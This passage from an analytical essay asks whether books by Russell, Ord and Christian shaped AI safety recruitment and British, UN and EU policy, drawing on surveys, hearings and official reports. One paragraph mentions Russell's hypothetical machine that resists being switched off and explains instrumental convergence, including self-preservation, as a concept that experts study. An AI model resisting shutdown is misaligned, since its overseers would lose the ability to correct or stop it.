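A share of 15% is substantial for something that takes as little effort as reading. The works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Singer were each among the most influential items on the list, as were organisations such as 80,000 Hours, so a single writer can evidently influence this group as much as an organisation.

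The shares also depend on how credit is assigned. When a friend recommended a book in passing, Rose usually credited the book, because another friend could have made the same recommendation but no other book would have had the same effect. Under this rule, personal contacts account for about 26% of respondents' first contacts. Counting every case that involved a friend, partner or relative raises the figure to 36%, or 79 of the 217 people.

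The survey's timing is the main difficulty in judging the three books' influence. Rose thought most of the recorded influences fell between 2015 and 2018, and the median respondent had first come across these ideas in 2015. *The Precipice* was only six months old when the survey began, and *The Alignment Problem* came out while it was running. New people had typically taken two to four years to come to the advisers' attention, so anyone Ord or Christian won over in 2020 would have done so between about 2022 and 2024.

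The sample also consists almost entirely of people who stayed. Rose warned that little could be learned from it about people who considered this work and turned away, so readers like Ada's friend would not appear in it. The survey is good evidence that writing can help bring people into longtermist work, but it can't test whether these three books did.

### Courses, fellowships and reading tests

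Training programmes are a natural place to ask newer recruits what brought them into AI safety. MATS, a fellowship that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with mentors, surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. The published results concern what the fellowship did for them, and the most common answers were better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30) and professional connections (24).

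One course did try to estimate its counterfactual effect. In 2022 its organisers accepted 342 people, of whom 18 already worked in AI safety. By early 2024 the number was 123, an increase of 105. The organisers compared people's career plans from before the course with what they later reported, and concluded that only 20 would not have been in the field without it. They were judging their own course, but the estimate still gives a useful sense of proportion, because it attributes less than a fifth of the increase to the course. The apparent effect of a popular book would probably shrink at least as much, since some of its readers go on to take courses whose organisers claim the same recruits.

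*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* reports a small 2022 pilot that bears on what persuades scientists who are not yet interested in AI safety. Its organisers randomly selected machine-learning researchers who had papers at three leading conferences. About 28 of them went through eight short readings and talks, and rated how much they liked each one, agreed with it and learned from it.

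The participants preferred technical material that machine-learning researchers had written for their colleagues. A series of posts by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ranked first, Russell's 2014 essay "Of Myths and Moonshine" ranked fifth, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI ranked last. Several participants disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on existential risk, and asked for empirical evidence. These results suggest that *The Precipice* would be a poor book to give a sceptical engineer, and that *Human Compatible* might do better because Russell is an AI researcher.

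But the organisers tested no books and did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. One commenter noticed that the best-liked pieces also tended to be less direct about extinction, so the researchers may have preferred them partly because there was less in them to disagree with. The effect of conversation is better documented. In a separate project, an interviewer discussed these risks with 97 AI researchers, and at a follow-up five to six months later 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. These were self-reports, and there was no comparison group.

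### Did Russell's approach spread?

A book could also change what people already in the field work on, but *Human Compatible* brought existing research to a wider audience. Russell founded CHAI at Berkeley in 2016, three years before the book, with a grant of about $5.6 million over five years. Also in 2016, he and three colleagues published a version of inverse reinforcement learning in which a human and a machine are partners in a game. Both earn rewards for satisfying the human's preferences, but only the human knows what those are. In 2017 they published the mathematics behind the robot that lets its owner switch it off.

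CHAI was also recruiting before the book appeared. Turner, already convinced by *Superintelligence*, won a place on CHAI's internship programme in 2018. Vael Gates, a neuroscience student at Berkeley, came to the centre through an interest in computational models of the mind and discovered AI safety there. For people who joined after 2019, it is hard to separate the influence of Russell's book from that of the internships, the funding or the chance to work with him.

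There is little sign that *Human Compatible* moved the wider field towards Russell's method. CHAI's work drew on reinforcement learning, which most safety researchers also focused on when Dan Hendrycks began a PhD at Berkeley. Hendrycks chose deep learning instead, and much of the field later turned to language models. AI companies did adopt reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fits Russell's principle of learning preferences from human behaviour. People compare a model's answers, and engineers use the comparisons to train it to give answers people prefer. But the engineers usually turn those judgements into a score for the model to maximise, which is close to the fixed objective Russell warned about. The method also did not come from the book, since researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published it in 2017, before the book came out.

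Russell's account of the danger may have spread further than his solution, but the evidence for even that is thin. In a later survey of AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Russell's machine that resists being switched off is an example, though a reader could remember it without knowing the term. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. Learning the arguments may have made some of the other experts worry, or they may have looked up the arguments because they were already worried.

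## Did the books shape policy?

Governments leave better records than readers do. Ministers' speeches, evidence to committees and official reports are mostly public, whereas a researcher's reasons for changing career usually are not. But a politician can quote a writer for decoration, and officials can act on a writer's ideas without naming anyone. Four tests help to tell real influence from the appearance of it:

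1. An official text or speech names the book or its author.
2. The timing fits, so the decision came after the book and officials had not already made it.
3. The content is distinctive to the book, and officials are unlikely to have found it elsewhere.
4. The people who made the decision say the book mattered.

The first test is the easiest to pass and provides the weakest evidence of influence. The fourth comes closest to showing whether policy would have been different without the book, although a minister may thank an author only out of politeness.

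### Boris Johnson at the United Nations

The clearest case is Boris Johnson's *PM speech at the UN General Assembly* (2021), which he gave as British prime minister on 22 September. He began with the fossil record, which shows that the average mammalian species lasts about a million years. Humans have existed for about 200,000. If the million years were one eighty-year life, he said, humanity would now be 16, old enough to drive and to unlock the drinks cabinet. He then quoted "the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord" as saying that "we are just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble".

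Nearly all of this is in *The Precipice*, except the car and the drinks cabinet. Ord uses the same million years, eighty-year life and age of sixteen, and the quotation matches the book almost word for word. The speech therefore passes the first test, though Johnson named only the author. It also passes the second, because the book had been out for 18 months. The image is distinctive enough to pass the third, but Ord had also made the comparison in a podcast interview, so Johnson's speechwriter could have taken it from there instead.

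The policies in the speech did not follow Ord's ranking of risks. Johnson was about to host the COP26 climate conference in Glasgow, and he asked other countries for commitments on "coal, cars, cash and trees". Ord puts the existential risk from AI a hundred times higher than the risk from climate change, and the risk from engineered pandemics about thirty times higher. Johnson mentioned Covid as a case of gloomy scientists being proved right. He mentioned AI once, as a tool start-ups were using to improve food production.

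Johnson was worried about AI before he quoted Ord. In September 2019, two weeks before *Human Compatible* came out, he had asked the same assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or terminators sent from the future to cull the human race. Two years later, he quoted Ord and did not mention terminators.

The climate policies did not come from the book either. Johnson reminded his audience that he had promised £11.6 billion in climate finance two years earlier, before Ord published the book. There is no sign that Johnson or his staff have credited Ord with any decision, so the speech fails the fourth test. Johnson used Ord's words at the General Assembly but did not present his priorities. UN News reported the speech at length, including the line about humanity's adolescence, but did not mention Ord.

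Ord's general argument, that humanity has gained power faster than wisdom, applies to carbon emissions too, so Johnson didn't necessarily misuse the book. But he was weeks away from hosting a climate summit and would have talked about the climate whatever he had been reading.

### Ord's work for the UN

Ord had already reached UN readers more directly through *Existential risks to humanity* (2020), a seven-page essay in the UN's *Human Development Report* for that year. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where he worked, quoted him as saying that the UN had engaged a good deal with individual dangers such as nuclear weapons, but less with existential risk as a whole. He also wrote *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?* (2022) for the 2021/2022 edition. The essays put his ideas in an official publication, but they appeared under his own name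 and do not show that the UN adopted his policies.

A stronger candidate for policy influence is the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* (2021), Secretary-General António Guterres's proposals for the organisation's future. UN staff asked Ord for advice while preparing it. He told them that "future generations" does not simply mean young people, and that international institutions should start to address risks worse than Covid-19, including existential ones. The published text includes both points. Guterres also proposed a special envoy for future generations and a report on global risks every five years, and called for regulation to keep AI "aligned with shared global values". Ord wrote on Twitter that he had never imagined seeing so many such proposals in one UN report.

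The content here matches Ord's ideas much more closely than Johnson's speech did, and officials had at least sought his opinion. But this is evidence of Ord's influence as an adviser rather than the influence of *The Precipice*, since he could have said the same things to the same people without having written it. Many other experts also contributed. The drafters also used his central concept loosely. They called the power to spread disinformation on a large scale and undermine scientific facts an existential risk, which goes well beyond Ord's definition.

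UN member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024, three years after Guterres suggested one. Of the official texts in this area, it is perhaps the most likely to reflect Ord's ideas, though any influence from the book would have come through several intermediate steps.

### The House of Lords and the missing risk officer

In Britain Ord asked for something specific. A House of Lords committee on risk planning called for evidence in December 2020, and Ord replied with *Three lines of defence*, a costed plan for managing extreme risks. He cited the 1 in 6 estimate from *The Precipice* and reprinted the book's whole table of risks as an annex. The plan had three layers:

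- eight small units inside government departments, each responsible for a type of risk or for how government handles it
- a deputy national security adviser for extreme risks, with an office to oversee the units
- an independent institute outside government to audit the system

Ord put the cost at £8.26 million a year. About half would have gone to the new bodies, and the adviser would have spent the rest on initial reforms. One of the eight units would have dealt with AI. It would have employed three civil servants and cost £260,000 a year, about half as much as the biological security unit.

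The committee published its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, in December 2021. It recommended an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a Government Chief Risk Officer, which sounds much like Ord's adviser and institute. But the committee had received 99 written submissions and heard 85 witnesses. Just before the recommendation, it credits other people, including the former minister Oliver Letwin and the statistician David Spiegelhalter, with the idea of a powerful independent body. Ord had described three lines of defence as best practice in industry, so the plan was not distinctive to him or his book. The committee also defined extreme risks far more broadly than Ord defines existential ones, including events that seriously damage society whether or not it recovers.

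These concerns may have reached the committee more directly, through its own members. They included the astronomer Martin Rees, who founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Lord Browne, one of the centre's affiliates. In the debate *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), the minister replying for the government said that Rees had "fathered—or perhaps grandfathered" the report. This is the kind of statement needed to meet the fourth test, but it credits Rees rather than Ord. Rees had also written a popular book about threats to civilisation, *Our Final Century* (2003), which has a better claim than Ord's to have helped bring about the inquiry, if any book did.

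The UK Government welcomed the report but said it had identified many of the improvements separately, through its own reviews and others such as the National Audit Office's study of preparations for Covid-19. This is believable, because by then the pandemic had been exposing the gaps for almost two years.

Ord kept pressing his case with *Future Proof* (2021), a set of proposals for British resilience on which he was the first of eleven named authors. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published it. Axios, in *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021), said it should be required reading for leaders and described the pandemic as an opportunity for such ideas. In February 2022 Ord and two colleagues followed it with *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy* (2022). That paper also cites the book's 1 in 6 estimate, and welcomes the government's promise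 in 2021 to build resilience to "low probability, catastrophic-impact events". The promise fits Ord's advice, but a security review written after a year of Covid would probably have included it anyway.

In March 2023 James Ginns, who worked on risk management at the same think tank, gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy in its session *UK Resilience* (2023). He called the government's new resilience framework a step in the right direction, but said that there was still no chief risk officer or independent resilience institute, and that the framework did not include three lines of defence. His testimony that these reforms had not happened is convincing because the think tank had lobbied for them and so had reason to report success.

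### Russell and Christian

No head of government is known to have quoted *Human Compatible* in a comparable way, but Russell has received a series of important invitations. In 2021 he gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, an annual series by a leading thinker, under the title *Living with Artificial Intelligence*. The four lectures covered the arrival of AI, its use in war, its effect on the economy and a future in which humans keep control. The first and last are close to the book's argument, and radio may have brought that argument to people who would never have bought the book. But a lecture series is another form of publication, and the BBC doesn't make policy, so the lectures aren't evidence that the book influenced it.

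On 25 July 2023, Russell testified before a US Senate subcommittee alongside Bengio and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The hearing gave him access to lawmakers, but it came almost four years after *Human Compatible* and eight months after ChatGPT, and neither of the other two witnesses was there because of a popular book.

European law offers even less evidence that the books shaped policy. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI Act sorted AI systems by their use and put strict duties on uses such as hiring and policing. A law built around Russell's argument would have started from how capable a system is and whether anyone can control it. Lawmakers strengthened the rules for the most capable general-purpose models later, after ChatGPT had drawn attention to them. If anything, the original proposal more closely resembles the opening third of Christian's book,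 but concern about unfair algorithms was widespread in Brussels before he published it.

For Christian, the most relevant document is *Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem*, an article from the Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The article treats the book as a warning to people who favour lethal autonomous weapons. The book evidently helped a military lawyer make an argument where future officers might read it, so it influenced a debate. But the article doesn't pass even the first test, because it is commentary rather than an official text. It is also slightly odd that the article draws on Christian's book, since Russell is the one who has campaigned against such weapons.

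### Did the books open doors?

Both Russell and Ord had access to governments before these books came out. More than 1,500 universities have used Russell's textbook, and in 2017 he showed diplomats at a UN meeting *Slaughterbots*, a short film he had helped make about swarms of killer drones. A Senate subcommittee looking for an expert on AI would have found him without *Human Compatible*. In 2014, six years before *The Precipice*, Ord co-wrote a report on existential risk from new technologies for the British government's science office. His publisher says that he has advised the US National Intelligence Council, the World Bank and the UK Prime Minister's Office, among others. The publisher uses this list to promote the book and gives no dates, but at least some of that access came before the book.

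The book may still have helped Ord. The essay in the UN report, the request for advice from Guterres's staff and the quotation by Johnson all came within 18 months of publication. Officials can also pass a book around, and speechwriters can quote from it. But the pandemic began in the month the book came out, and people who had studied catastrophes were suddenly in demand. The Lords committee also took evidence from several of the Cambridge centre's researchers, so witnesses did not need a well-reviewed book to be heard. *The Precipice* probably made Ord easier to find and quote, but it is much harder to show that it gave him access he would not otherwise have had.

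### What changed in 2023

Heads of government began to talk seriously about extinction from AI in 2023, between two and a half and four years after the three books came out. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In March 2023 Russell, Bengio and many others signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 30 May hundreds of experts signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most-cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote, "The government is looking very carefully at this." That November he hosted an international summit on AI safety.

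By 2023, when Sunak was in office, voters could talk to the technology themselves, and the people building it were warning about it. These changes explain Sunak's interest in AI risk far better than the books do. *The Precipice* contained the same arguments in 2021, when Johnson quoted its author but then turned to the subject of coal.

The books could still have influenced policy indirectly, through the people who signed. Bengio had read Russell before ChatGPT alarmed him. The May statement also groups AI with the dangers Ord compares it to, but this is weak evidence of his influence, because Rees and others had grouped such threats together for years. Personal networks look more important. Jade Leung, one of Ord's co-authors on *Future Proof*, later became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. She was already researching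 AI governance when she worked with him, so her route into government didn't depend on his book.

The sums show how much the mood had changed. The three civil servants Ord proposed for AI risk would have cost £260,000 a year, but the government did not adopt his scheme. In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, it announced £100 million for the taskforce that grew into the AI Safety Institute. Part of the taskforce's original purpose was to help Britain build and use the new models, which Ord had not asked for.
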